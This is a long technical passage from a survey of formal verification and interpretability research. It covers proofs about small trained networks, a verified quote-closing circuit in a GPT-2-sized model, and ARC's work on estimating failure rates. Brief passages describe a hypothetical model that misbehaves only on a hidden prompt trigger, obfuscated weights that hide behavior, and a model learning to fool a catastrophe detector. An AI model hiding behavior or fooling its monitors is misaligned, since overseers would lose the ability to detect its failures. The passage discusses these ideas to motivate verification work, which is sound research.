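| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

A bound of 100% would be vacuous, because assuming that the ReLUs contribute nothing would give the same bound. The proved bounds are lower than that but 11 to 16 times the actual errors. One reason is that the real rectangles vary in width and often don't cover their own angles. Another is that errors in neighboring rectangles partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues had no efficient way to calculate by how much. When they applied the method to whole ReLUs instead of the |x| part, the bounds rose to between 81% and 131%, and the one for frequency 12 became vacuous.

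In 100 of the 151 networks, each ReLU's input and output had the same main frequency. Yip and colleagues computed error bounds for each key frequency of these networks, 358 cases in all. The actual error was below 10% in 295 cases, and the median bound for those cases was 47%.

These figures cover only the main contribution of the ReLUs and leave out several smaller ones, so none of them is an accuracy bound. At least one of the smaller contributions matters when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. Their average is then close to the center, and the formula gives every answer nearly the same score. Yip and colleagues found that most ReLUs also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, which favors the right answer in these cases. A proof of the whole network's accuracy would have to include this effect. Enumeration already shows that the networks get all 3,481 pairs right.

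### When an idealized network is right and the real one is wrong

The cosine explanation doesn't fit every network that learns modular addition. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained simpler networks with 256 ReLUs and no attention, using p = 97. The networks' input weights were close to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value instead of varying smoothly.

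Swaroop also trained networks on data in which 30% of the answers were wrong. These networks answered 0.40% of new pairs correctly. Swaroop then replaced their weights with ideal waves of the same frequencies and phases, and accuracy rose to 95.8%.

This is evidence about what the networks had learned, but testing an explanation this way is risky because an idealized network can work well even if the real one hardly works at all. Proving anything about the real network also requires bounding the difference between the two, as Wu and colleagues did for permutations.

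### Composing permutations by elimination

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with 128 ReLUs, on 40% of the pairs. Each ReLU receives the sum of two numbers, one determined by the first permutation in the pair and one by the second. The ReLU's output raises or lowers the scores of the 120 answers.

According to Wu and colleagues' explanation, the networks rule out wrong answers. In the simplest case, each position has a fixed number, and there is one ReLU for every choice of a starting position j and a final position i. Suppose that permutation y comes first and x second. Let r be the position to which y moves the object from j, and let s be the position from which x moves an object to i. The ReLU computes

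ReLU(aₛ − aᵣ)

where aₛ and aᵣ are the numbers for those positions. If the combined permutation moves j to i, then r and s are the same and the output is 0. Otherwise the output may be positive, and it lowers the score of every answer that moves j to i.

The right answer therefore never loses points. If the numbers are all different, a wrong answer's differences add up to zero but are not all zero, so at least one is positive and the answer loses points.

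Take three positions with the numbers 0, 1 and 3, and suppose that both permutations leave everything in place.

| Answer | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Leave everything in place | 0 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Swap 2 and 3 | 2 |
| Swap 1 and 3 | 3 |
| Move 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1 | 3 |
| Move 1 to 3, 3 to 2 and 2 to 1 | 3 |

The right answer leads by 1 point. Every other pair of permutations produces the same six losses, but assigned to different answers. The right answer's lead is the same for every pair, so one run is enough to find it. Wu and colleagues call this symmetry bi-equivariance.

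With five objects, the simplest circuit needs 5² = 25 ReLUs. Trained networks combine several circuits, some of which use larger sets of vectors in place of the five positions. Earlier work observed that networks learn one of the possible circuits much more often than another that uses matrices of the same size. The number of ReLUs required helps to explain this, since the common circuit needs at least 25 and the rare one at least 100.

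### Comparing the lead with the difference

No trained network follows this pattern exactly, so the proof has to account for the deviations:

1. Use the explanation to label each ReLU and build an idealized network that follows the pattern exactly.
2. Run the idealized network once to find M, the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer.
3. For each pair x and y, calculate a limit L(x, y) on how much of that lead the difference between the two networks could remove.
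4. Count the pairs for which M > L(x, y).

L is the most that the right answer's score could fall plus the most that any wrong answer's score could rise. For example, if the right answer leads by 1, its score could fall by at most 0.3, and no wrong answer's score could rise by more than 0.5, then L is at most 0.8. This is less than the lead, so the real network must still be right.

A false explanation cannot lead to a false guarantee. The idealized network it produces would differ greatly from the real one, so L would be large and few pairs would count toward the guarantee.

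Step 3 still goes through all 14,400 pairs, but the proof saves time by not calculating 120 scores for each one. The idealized network supplies the lead, and a general inequality limits the change in all 120 scores at once. The work therefore grows with the square of the number of permutations instead of the cube. The proof took an average of 0.75 seconds, about a third of the 2.20 seconds that brute force took.

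### Which networks passed

The proof gave a lower bound on accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. The average bound was 50.4%, but most bounds were either nearly 100% or 0%. The true accuracy was close to 100% for all 100 networks.

Wu and colleagues examined the networks with poor bounds and found two ways they did not fit the explanation. In some, the ReLUs in a circuit did not all use the same set of numbers, so the output was no longer 0 when r and s were the same, and the symmetry failed. These networks also had larger weights and a higher training loss, which suggests that training had reached a worse solution. Other networks lacked some of the ReLUs needed for a complete circuit. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as the modular-addition networks approximate an integral.

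Forty-five networks had one or both of these problems. The other 55 had an average bound of 91.7% and account for nearly all of the overall average. Wu and colleagues divided the networks this way after seeing which bounds were poor, but both problems are visible in the weights.

The explanation fits some other tasks less well. For permutations of four objects, 48% of the networks deviated from it, and for the 60 permutations of five objects made with an even number of swaps, 78% did.

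### Why the coset explanation gave only 0%

Dashiell Stander, Qinan Yu and colleagues published a different explanation of these networks in 2024, based on cosets, which here are sets such as the 24 permutations that move object 1 to position 2. They noticed that the number a ReLU receives from each permutation depends almost entirely on the permutation's coset. Each ReLU outputs zero when the combined permutation belongs to a particular set, and otherwise favors answers outside that set.

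This explanation is consistent with the process of elimination described above, where the set contains the permutations that move j to i. But it doesn't specify how large a ReLU's output is when the combined permutation lies outside the set. If the output were close to 0 for many such pairs of inputs, the wrong answers' scores would hardly fall. The explanation also doesn't specify how much a ReLU changes each answer's score, and it omits a constant that the network adds to each score.

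A proof must cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves unspecified. Wu and colleagues built idealized networks by averaging the weights within each coset. In these networks, the right answer had a lead, but the upper bound on the difference from the real network was much larger than that lead. The accuracy bound was 0% in every case, even for networks they trained without the added constants.

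Later work on modular addition supports the coset idea. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the known solutions are all versions of one algorithm based on "approximate cosets". At frequency 12 and p = 59, for example, numbers that differ by 5 are neighbors on the circle, because 12 × 5 = 60, which is 1 modulo 59. A ReLU that is on for 0 may therefore also be on for 5, 10, 49 and 54. Each group of ReLUs with the same frequency narrows down the answer differently, and the groups together determine it.

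McCracken and colleagues also prove that a network needs few frequencies. By their formula, six random frequencies are enough for p = 59 to give at least a 95% chance that the correct answer's score exceeds every other score by more than a tenth of the correct answer's score. The formula assumes perfect cosine waves, so it doesn't bound the accuracy of a particular trained network. The result makes the coset explanation more plausible as a general description but doesn't supply the details that Wu and colleagues needed for their proof.

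### Is the proof useful if brute force takes two seconds?

The permutation proof is a worse way to guarantee accuracy than brute force in almost every respect. Brute force gave the exact accuracy of all 100 networks. The proof ran about a second and a half faster per network, not counting the time needed to find the explanation or label the ReLUs. The labeling program was unreliable enough that Wu and colleagues ran it several times for each network and kept the labels that gave the best bound.

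They reply that the proof tests an explanation, whereas brute force gives the same result whether or not anyone understands the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

For the permutation networks, the reply largely succeeds when the bound is high. The bound rules out the problem in Swaroop's experiment because the idealized network must be close to the real one as well as correct. Wu and colleagues discovered that they didn't understand nearly half of the 100 networks only when the proofs failed, even though all 100 fitted the earlier observations about individual ReLUs.

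Stander and colleagues had tested the coset explanation in the more usual way, by changing parts of the networks. Wu and colleagues repeated their tests on networks that add modulo 53, where the explanation cannot hold in its original form because 53 is prime and there are no suitable cosets. Swapping the weights for the two inputs reduced accuracy to 1% in the permutation networks and 3.85% in the addition networks, and replacing each ReLU with an absolute value improved both kinds of network. Since the tests gave similar results where the original explanation cannot hold, they provide only weak support for it. If McCracken and colleagues are right, however, the two kinds of network partly work in the same way, which might be why the results agree.

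The bounds of 0% are weaker evidence against the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their coset proof may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions, so a different proof based on the same explanation might give a better bound. The comparison therefore depends partly on the quality of the two proofs, both written by supporters of one of the explanations.

A high bound doesn't confirm every part of an explanation. The permutation proof requires the idealized network to be symmetric and close to the real one, but it finds the right answer's lead by running the idealized network, so it doesn't explain why that answer scores highest. The result also depends on what the proof measures. Wu and colleagues got no meaningful limits when they tried to bound the networks' loss, which reflects the probability the networks assign to the right answer.

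*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) concludes from the studies of modular addition and permutations that more detailed explanations give better bounds. The permutation results support this, but the modular-addition results add little. The best evidence that the ReLUs in the modular-addition networks approximate an integral is the actual error of 3% to 5%, which Yip and colleagues found by running every input. The proved limits of 48% to 70% are weaker evidence because they would also allow a much poorer approximation.

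## A GPT-2-sized model checked on 1,280 prompts

Each network in the last two sections learned a single task, which determined its possible inputs. A language model accepts almost any text, far too much to list, so someone has to choose which prompts a guarantee will cover. In 2026, an independent researcher specified 1,280 prompts about closing quotation marks and verified four properties of a small circuit on all of them. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that is supposed to do one job by itself. This one is inside a language model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

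This is a preprint with a single author, and the researcher had to rebuild the model before any proof was practical.

### Four properties of a very small transformer

The researcher started with a transformer of about 8,000 parameters that reads 32 different tokens. It learned to close a quotation with the type of mark that opened it, and to do the same for brackets. Each task has 128 possible inputs, and training continued until the model chose the right closing token for all of them. The researcher then extracted a circuit for each task and verified four properties:

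1. The circuit chooses the same closing token as a short reference program. Only the candidate closing tokens count, not the rest of the vocabulary.
2. Changing parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task does not change the choice.
3. Every connection in the circuit is necessary, in the sense that removing it changes the choice for at least one input.
4. The choice stays the same if the numbers from which the model computes its final scores change slightly.

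Enumeration can settle the first three properties. It involves running the circuit on all 128 inputs, comparing the outputs for inputs that should give the same answer, and repeating the runs with each connection removed. The researcher calls the first property a sanity check because enumeration can settle it. The fourth covers infinitely many possible values, so it needs a proof.

That proof is short if the model's last step is linear. Suppose the right token leads by 0.08, and the lead equals 3r₁ − r₂ plus a constant, where r₁ and r₂ are the internal numbers. If each can change by up to ε, the lead can fall by at most 4ε, so the right token stays ahead for any ε below 0.02.

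Normalization, which rescales the model's internal numbers, makes this step harder. The researcher first used a version of normalization that is linear within each of many regions. The solver had to show that the permitted changes stayed within one region, and it returned "unknown" if they did not. In one retrained model, half of the inputs for each task were too close to a region's boundary for the solver to show this, although a search found no change that altered the model's choice. A model without normalization had no such boundaries, and the proof succeeded.

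### Rebuilding the model

The same direct approach was impractical at GPT-2 size. In attention, the model multiplies numbers it has computed by each other, first to work out each token's weight and then to apply the weights. A solver that handles linear constraints cannot represent these products exactly. The larger model also has many more layers, connections and on-off choices. The researcher therefore changed the model in four steps.

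The first step was to use piecewise-linear parts where possible. A standard transformer computes attention weights with softmax, which uses exponentials and gives every token a nonzero weight. Sparsemax is a piecewise-linear replacement that subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold set so that the weights add up to 1.

| Token's score | Softmax weight | Sparsemax weight |
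|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 35% | 25% |
| 0 | 8% | 0% |

The researcher also replaced the smooth function in GPT-2's MLP layers with LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant. Training a model with sparsemax instead of softmax raised its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, from 3.134 to 3.197.

The second step was to remove normalization. Training from scratch with the piecewise-linear version had raised the loss by 0.184, much more than sparsemax had. Training with ordinary normalization and removing it afterward raised the loss by only 0.0087. Ordinary normalization divides by a standard deviation that the model calculates for each input. The researcher gradually replaced this with fixed values while training continued for 5,000 steps. Dividing by a fixed value is linear, so it can be merged into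 the neighboring weights.

The third step replaced the circuit's attention heads, the units that work side by side in each layer, with short programs. Each program chooses which tokens to attend to by their identity and position, for example "attend to quotation marks". This removes the products that were hard to verify. Different attention patterns can lead to the same answer, so the researcher accepted a program if the circuit still made the same choices, even if the original head had attended to other tokens. An accepted program therefore does not necessarily describe how the original head worked.

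The fourth step was to retrain only some of the parameters. In the small model, ordinary retraining after this kind of replacement sometimes left the program with no effect on the answers, and penalizing the model for not depending on the program could move the program's job to a different head. At GPT-2 size, the researcher froze all the parameters except those that determine what the program heads copy and how the copied information affects the rest of the model. A cryptographic fingerprint lets others check that the frozen parameters did not change.

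Freezing them means that, with the program heads switched off, the retrained model computes exactly what it did before retraining. Anything it has newly learned must therefore pass through those heads. This doesn't rule out other routes that existed before retraining.

### What the check established

The finished circuit for closing quotes is a chain of three connections, from the input tokens to the first MLP layer, then to one program head, then to the final scores. All four properties hold on the 1,280 prompts. The required robustness limit was 0.01, and the least robust prompt tolerates changes of up to 0.01515.

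Removing any one of the three connections changes the choice on 640 prompts, exactly half of the list. The circuit is a chain, so a break anywhere stops information about the prompt from reaching the scores. The circuit then presumably always gives the same answer, which is wrong for half the prompts. The necessity property is informative for a circuit with several parallel routes, but here it follows almost directly from the circuit's shape.

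The check took 66.61 seconds, including about 16 seconds to combine the circuit's matrices and about 0.04 seconds for each prompt. Each prompt fixes the program's choice of tokens and the sign of each LeakyReLU's input, so the verifier only has to add and multiply, which it does in exact fractions. Unlike Reluplex, it doesn't need to search. It in effect enumerates the prompts and does a robustness calculation for each one.

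As with the program Murray tested, exact fractions don't account for rounding in the model that actually runs. The researcher encountered rounding while removing normalization, because merging the fixed values into the weights could produce large apparent differences in a low-precision number format.

### What the check leaves out

The proof covers only the three-connection circuit, not the other attention heads and MLP layers that also contribute to the scores when the rebuilt model runs normally. It also compares only the candidate closing tokens, so it doesn't show that the model would output either of them rather than some other word. Running the complete model on the 1,280 prompts would be easy and would show what it outputs for them.

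The researcher trained a new model of GPT-2's size with different parts, removed its normalization and replaced the relevant attention with a program. The proof shows that a language model of this size can contain a verifiable circuit for closing quotes, but not how the original GPT-2 closes them.

The prompt list also limits the result. The researcher originally planned to find circuits in the trained model and test them on held-out prompts, using each set only once. In the last of these attempts, the quote circuit gave the wrong answer on one test prompt. The researcher then combined the development and test prompts into the list of 1,280 and used the whole list to choose the program, retrain the circuit and verify it. This left no unseen prompts for a fair test of the finished circuit, and the researcher makes no claims about other prompts in the preprint. The result therefore doesn't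 establish that the circuit closes quotes correctly in general.

Another experiment in the preprint shows that a list of examples can easily miss a problem. The researcher looked for a short program to describe an existing quote circuit and found one that agreed with it on every example in a dataset. A solver then found a three-token input on which they disagreed: an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The program chose the expected double quotation mark, but the circuit chose a single one. For a bracket circuit, the solver proved that a short program agreed with the circuit on every input in the chosen domain.

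In the GPT-2-sized model, the extracted bracket circuit made the right choice on every test prompt, but only when it included all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it hardly narrows down where the model does the task. The quote circuit has only three connections, although closing quotes is the same task with different symbols. This difference doesn't show that the model handles quotes more simply, because the researcher extracted the bracket circuit from the model but built the quote circuit. It does show that a three-connection circuit for one task is no evidence that a similar task will have one.

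### Three other attempts

Other researchers have tried to get guarantees of different kinds about parts of a network without rebuilding it around a program. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to find circuits in image networks. For language models, *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) issues certificates for copies of a model's layers, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* outlines a way to generate compact proofs automatically.

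| Work | Networks tested | What it provides | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadad and colleagues | Small image networks | A proof that the circuit's scores stay close to the full network's | Every small change to the chosen images |
| Andric | Language models with up to about 3 billion parameters | Measured differences between copied and original layers | Two to ten prompts |
| *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* | Mainly a story-writing model with 33 million parameters | A method for bounding a model's loss, so far vacuous for a full model | A dataset |

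### Circuits that provably agree with the network

Researchers usually test a circuit by switching off the rest of the network and checking whether the answers stay the same on sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues replace the samples with a proof. They connect the full network and the circuit to the same input and treat the pair as one large network. They then use α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the recent contests, to try to prove that the two sets of scores never differ by more than a chosen tolerance, however the input changes within set limits.

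The search starts with the whole network and goes through its parts one by one, removing each if the proof still succeeds without it. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same search using only sample inputs. The table shows how many of the resulting circuits stayed within the tolerance for every allowed change to the input.

| Images | Circuits within tolerance, sampling | Circuits within tolerance, proof | Average parts in a circuit, sampling and proof | Average time for proof (seconds) |
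|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 2,971 |
| MNIST digits | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 612 |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 991 |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 180 |

The sampling method took less than a third of a second on average, but it usually found a circuit that failed somewhere near the images used to find it. The proved circuits needed only about one to three more parts. Their 100% figures are true by construction, since the search never removes a part without a proof. The sampling results are more informative because they show how often a circuit that passes ordinary tests can fail on inputs very close to the tested ones.

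The values assigned to the switched-off parts can also affect the result. Setting them to zero is common but may put the network in a state that never occurs naturally. Hadad and colleagues therefore use a second kind of proof, which lets these parts take any values that inputs in a chosen region would produce. Between 38% and 58% of the circuits found by setting the other parts to zero met this standard, depending on the dataset.

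They also show why it isn't enough to check that removing any single part makes a circuit fail. Suppose a network takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and should output x₂. It outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts output 1. One circuit has three parts, which output x₂, x₁ and x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the circuit is correct. Removing any single part makes it wrong, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a smaller circuit that is still correct. If a circuit must pass both kinds of proof, and certain conditions hold, adding parts can never make it fail. The one-by-one search then always ends with a circuit from which no combination of parts can be removed.

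*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that proofs of this kind certify a circuit's behavior without identifying a unique correct circuit, so a different circuit might pass the same proof. It adds that this method and the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues still work only on small models.

### BlockCert's certificates

Andric's method applies to much larger models, but its certificates are empirical summaries, not proofs. The method copies each block of a language model (an attention layer and the MLP layer that follows it) into a simple format, runs the copy and the original on a few prompts, and records how much their outputs differ. Anyone can repeat the measurement and use cryptographic fingerprints to confirm that the files are the same. Andric says the certificates offer no guarantee for unseen inputs.

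In these experiments, the copies use the original weights unchanged, so any differences come from how the two programs carry out the calculations. A version of TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) made entirely of such copies predicted text almost exactly as well as the original on ten prompts totaling 251 tokens. This shows that the copying works, as expected, but the copies are no easier to understand than the original blocks.

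Andric also proved a theorem, checked by the proof assistant Lean, about how errors in the blocks add up. Let εᵢ be the largest error that block i can introduce, and let Lᵢ be the most by which it can magnify a difference in its input. For three blocks,

total error ≤ ε₁L₂L₃ + ε₂L₃ + ε₃

The theorem requires each εᵢ to hold for every possible input, but Andric measured them only on the prompts. Even if they held for every input, the bound would be too large to be useful. The errors for five of TinyLlama's 22 blocks were between 0.002 and 0.041, and the calculated limits on how much a block can magnify an error were between 160,000 and 600,000. If the other blocks are similar, the error from the first block alone is multiplied by 21 such numbers, which gives a bound above 10¹⁰⁰, whereas the largest difference Andric observed was about 2.13.

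Another of Andric's experiments shows how far these limits exceed the measured effects. Reducing the output of one MLP layer in block 15 to about a third of its size changed that block's output by about 4.26 and the model's final internal values by up to 42. The six blocks after it therefore magnified the change by about ten times, while the calculated limits allowed for more than 10³⁰ times.

### Compact proofs from learned features

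So far, people have had to write compact proofs by hand for each kind of model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* proposes automating this with crosscoders. A crosscoder is a separate network trained to represent a model's internal values at many layers as combinations of a shared set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Because every crosscoder has the same form, a single proof method could work for any model that has one.

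The method goes through the model layer by layer and limits how far the crosscoder's description can be from the true values:

error after this layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference, so the errors multiply much as they do in Andric's theorem. The bound is vacuous for a full model but not within a single MLP layer.

Part of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron. Suppose that three features contribute 3, −1 and 0.5 to the input of a ReLU. Its output is 2.5, but a proof that uses only the largest contribution would give 3. Unless the proof includes a calculation of how the smaller contributions combine, its error bound has to cover errors of up to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The more the largest contribution dominates, the smaller this bound can be.

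In the story-writing model, the largest contribution averaged 30% of the total. Penalizing smaller contributions while training the crosscoder raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder still described the model almost as well. With a somewhat stronger emphasis on single features, keeping only the largest contribution to each neuron in one middle layer preserved 63% of the full description's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty.

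These results measure the crosscoder and don't prove bounds on the model. They cover only the MLP layers because the method doesn't yet fully handle attention or normalization. The descriptions get worse in later layers. Replacing the model's values with the crosscoder's version recovered more than 90% of the MLP's contribution to performance in the first layer, but only 13% in the last.

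## Whether the guarantees can grow beyond small networks

Verifying the quote circuit required rebuilding the model and settling for a fixed list of prompts. A broader guarantee for an ordinary language model faces three obstacles: the number of possible input texts, the computation needed to reason about the network, and the lack of a precise statement of what the model should do. Proposals for scaling up differ mainly in which obstacle they are designed to avoid.

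### The number of possible texts

GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 50,257¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁴⁸¹⁴, possible texts. At a million runs a second, checking every two-token text would take 42 minutes, and checking every three-token text would take four years.

With numbers this large, enumeration is impossible, but proof may still be possible. Verifiers can prove properties of regions that contain infinitely many points. The cubic proof for the transformers that find the largest number covered far more sequences than anyone could run, because one explanation applied to most of them.

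Accuracy bounds face a different problem with text, because nearly all of the 10⁴⁸¹⁴ sequences are gibberish. An average over them would be as uninformative about ordinary use as the average over all pixel patterns was about digits. A useful average needs a distribution of realistic texts, which nobody can write down. Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), points out in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that only measurement can show how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice. Any proof about a language model's average behavior in use would therefore depend partly on statistics.

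### Why the worst case is hard for transformers too

Katz and colleagues' argument from 3-SAT carries over to transformers. The model receives one token for each variable, either 0 or 1, so the construction doesn't need extra ReLUs to exclude values between 0 and 1, such as 0.5. Attention can bring the tokens' values together at the last position, and the ReLUs in an MLP layer can evaluate the clauses and count how many are true. Deciding whether any input makes this count equal the number of clauses then means solving the 3-SAT problem.

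One could also build a model that misbehaves only when the prompt contains the two prime factors of a particular 600-digit number. A complete verifier would have to return those factors as its counterexample, and nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer.

According to Winer, most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code except which outputs it gives for which inputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way to hide its behavior, studying the finished weights would be hopeless. ARC therefore wants to watch the network during training and record each new structure as it forms.

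Ordinary training isn't designed to hide anything, so these arguments don't establish how hard it is to analyze a typical trained network. Finding that out requires experiments, and the most direct experiment uses tiny networks.

### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. A recurrent network reads the numbers one at a time and updates a short list of internal values after each:

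new values = ReLU(W × old values + w × number)

After reading the last number, the network scores each position and answers with the one that scores highest. The numbers are drawn from a normal distribution, so they can take any real value.

| Internal values | Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
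| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No |

Explaining a network, in ARC's sense, requires estimating its accuracy by reasoning from the weights instead of running it on sample inputs. The practical test is whether this estimate is as accurate as one from random sampling with the same amount of computation.

In an ideal version of the smallest network, which ARC built by hand, the two internal values end up as max(0, x₁ − x₀) and max(0, x₀ − x₁), where x₀ is the first number and x₁ the second. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so it is x₀ if the first value is positive and x₁ if the second value is positive.

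The trained network only approximates this. Its choice depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with different values of a₀ and a₁ in six regions of the plane. In four regions the answer is always right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ differ by about 1 part in 2¹¹, so the line where the network changes its answer is tilted very slightly away from x₀ = x₁. The inputs between the two lines make up this share of the total:

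1/(2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1 in 13,000

The calculated error rate is very close to the measured one. The calculation took a few operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

ARC also has a stricter test, surprise accounting, which adds up how surprising, in bits, each fact that must be checked for the explanation is. A sign that was equally likely to be plus or minus adds one bit. For the 10-parameter network, the signs and sizes of the weights add 14 bits, four comparisons add 4, and the near-equality of a₀ and a₁ in two regions adds 22, for a total of 40. ARC's standard for full understanding is that the total is no more than the number of bits training needed to select the weights, and 40 bits plausibly meets it.

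Checking regions one by one doesn't scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work with approximate symmetries, and its method roughly matched sampling.

For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for neurons with recognizable functions. It found one that computes the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and others that compute the largest number excluding one particular position. Excluding a position changes the maximum only if that position holds the largest number, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network that is 99% accurate but needs 22 neurons. The trained network has 16, and ARC could explain only five of them. The other 11 are mostly more densely connected, and ARC had no way to account for the errors in its approximations. ARC says that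 matching sampling on this network would be "a major research breakthrough".

Readers of ARC's post have since made some progress. One found that a few simple quantities, such as the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared, predict the values of four neurons well. Another found that nearly every neuron matters, and that the internal values move along a spiral whose angle encodes the position. ARC replied that an explanation would have to derive such patterns from the weights, not just observe them. The second reader then worked out the network's final values for given patterns of active ReLUs. However, neither reader posted an accuracy estimate to compare with sampling.

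The number of parameters is a poor measure of this difficulty. Gross and colleagues proved an accuracy bound of 95% for transformers with 8,320 parameters, but those transformers have a single attention layer, while the recurrent network applies the same weights ten times in a row. ARC's standard is also different. The 95% bound is proven, but it is a worse estimate of the true accuracy than sampling gives. Complete verifiers can also prove or disprove properties of ACAS Xu networks with 13,000 parameters without anyone understanding those networks. The failure at 432 parameters is therefore strong evidence that explaining a network is hard, but much weaker evidence about what a solver can prove.

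### Writing down what "harmless" means

A faster verifier would not help with a property that nobody can define precisely. "The answer is the largest of the four numbers" can be written in one line of mathematics, but "the answer is harmless" has no such definition, and substitute rules are easy to get around. For example, a developer could require that a model never print a certain password, but a model that spelled it backward would satisfy the rule and still reveal the password.

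Winer says ARC would need a mathematically defined function that scores how good a model's outputs, or the resulting states of the world, are. The function could be far too slow to use, as long as it is well defined. He calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. One idea is to defer hard questions to the user's later judgment, but then the definition has to distinguish improving the user's situation from persuading the user that it has improved.

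ARC's *Competing with sampling* gets around the missing definition by using a "catastrophe detector". This is a second AI system, C, that examines an output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. For a model M and a distribution of inputs x, the rate of catastrophes is then

E[C(M(x))]

This quantity is precise even though nobody has defined "catastrophic" in words. Whether it is the right quantity depends entirely on C, and ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than C could learn to fool C. One way to make C more reliable is to let a weaker but trusted model examine each output for a very long time. C would then be too slow to check everything the model being tested does, which is why one would want to reason about C in advance.

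When the detector serves as the specification, the specification is a large neural network too, so the verifier has to cover both networks in one proof. People also have to trust a specification they can't read. Even the short, readable ACAS Xu properties included one that most of the networks violated for reasons Katz and colleagues considered acceptable.

### Proofs relative to a model of the world

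Some researchers think better specifications can make guarantees scale. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in that model.

The approach is most promising when nobody has to analyze the network. If an AI system writes a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, a small, trusted checker can verify the proof, however large the system is. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, as Carcara's checks of PICID's proofs showed. Similarly, a controller can check each proposed action against a rule already proved safe, and fall back on a safe action if the proposal fails.

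Teuber and colleagues' work on VerticalCAS follows the same plan on a small scale. Their world model is a set of equations for how two aircraft move, and the specification is that the aircraft never collide.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, so a proof can be no more reliable than the model that connects the two. He argues that we are far from having models detailed enough for the threats people worry about most, such as a model of what a new DNA sequence would do in the human body.

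Even in aircraft collision avoidance, where the physics is well understood, the proofs by Teuber and colleagues and by Bak and Tran restrict how the intruder may fly. People can widen these assumptions one at a time because they know how aircraft behave. Nobody has a comparable list of assumptions for a system that talks to millions of people, and no published proof covers such a system.

Dickson's objection is weaker for software. Apart from hardware faults, the rules of a programming language exactly model what a program does, so a property proved about a program can be almost certain to hold when the program runs. But someone still has to write the right specification for each program, and a correct program can serve a harmful purpose. This approach could therefore make much of what a powerful AI system produces more trustworthy, but it would not show that the system itself is safe.

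### Estimates instead of proofs

ARC would rather give up proof than limit itself to problems with exact models. It aims to estimate how often a network fails by reasoning from the weights, which might reveal failures too rare to show up in any test.

ARC illustrates the advantage with a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who knows the catastrophe has this structure can estimate each chance from about a million samples and multiply the estimates to get 10⁻¹⁸. Observing one such catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

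The conjecture behind this work is the matching sampling principle. Averaging a network's output over 1/ε² random inputs gives an estimate with an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. ARC conjectures that, for any network, there is an explanation that allows an estimator to do at least as well in about the same time:

E_c[(G(c) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x M(c, x)]

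G(c) is the estimate, x is the random part of the input, and c is a randomly chosen context for the question. An earlier version of the principle had no c, so the explanation could just be the answer. With many possible contexts, the explanation can't contain every answer, because ARC limits it to roughly the length of the network's weights.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Mainly, this means it must not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network reads n bits and outputs 0 or 1, and a rough analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0. The network then outputs 1 on all 100 test inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. Without further explanation of these outputs, a mechanistic estimator must estimate 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in its analysis implies a 1 on any other input.

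A proof based on the same hundred runs would give a lower bound of 100/2ⁿ, because it must allow for the worst case on the remaining inputs. ARC's estimator may instead rely on a reasonable guess, for example that two quantities with no known connection are independent, so its result can be too high or too low.

### What ARC can do with random networks

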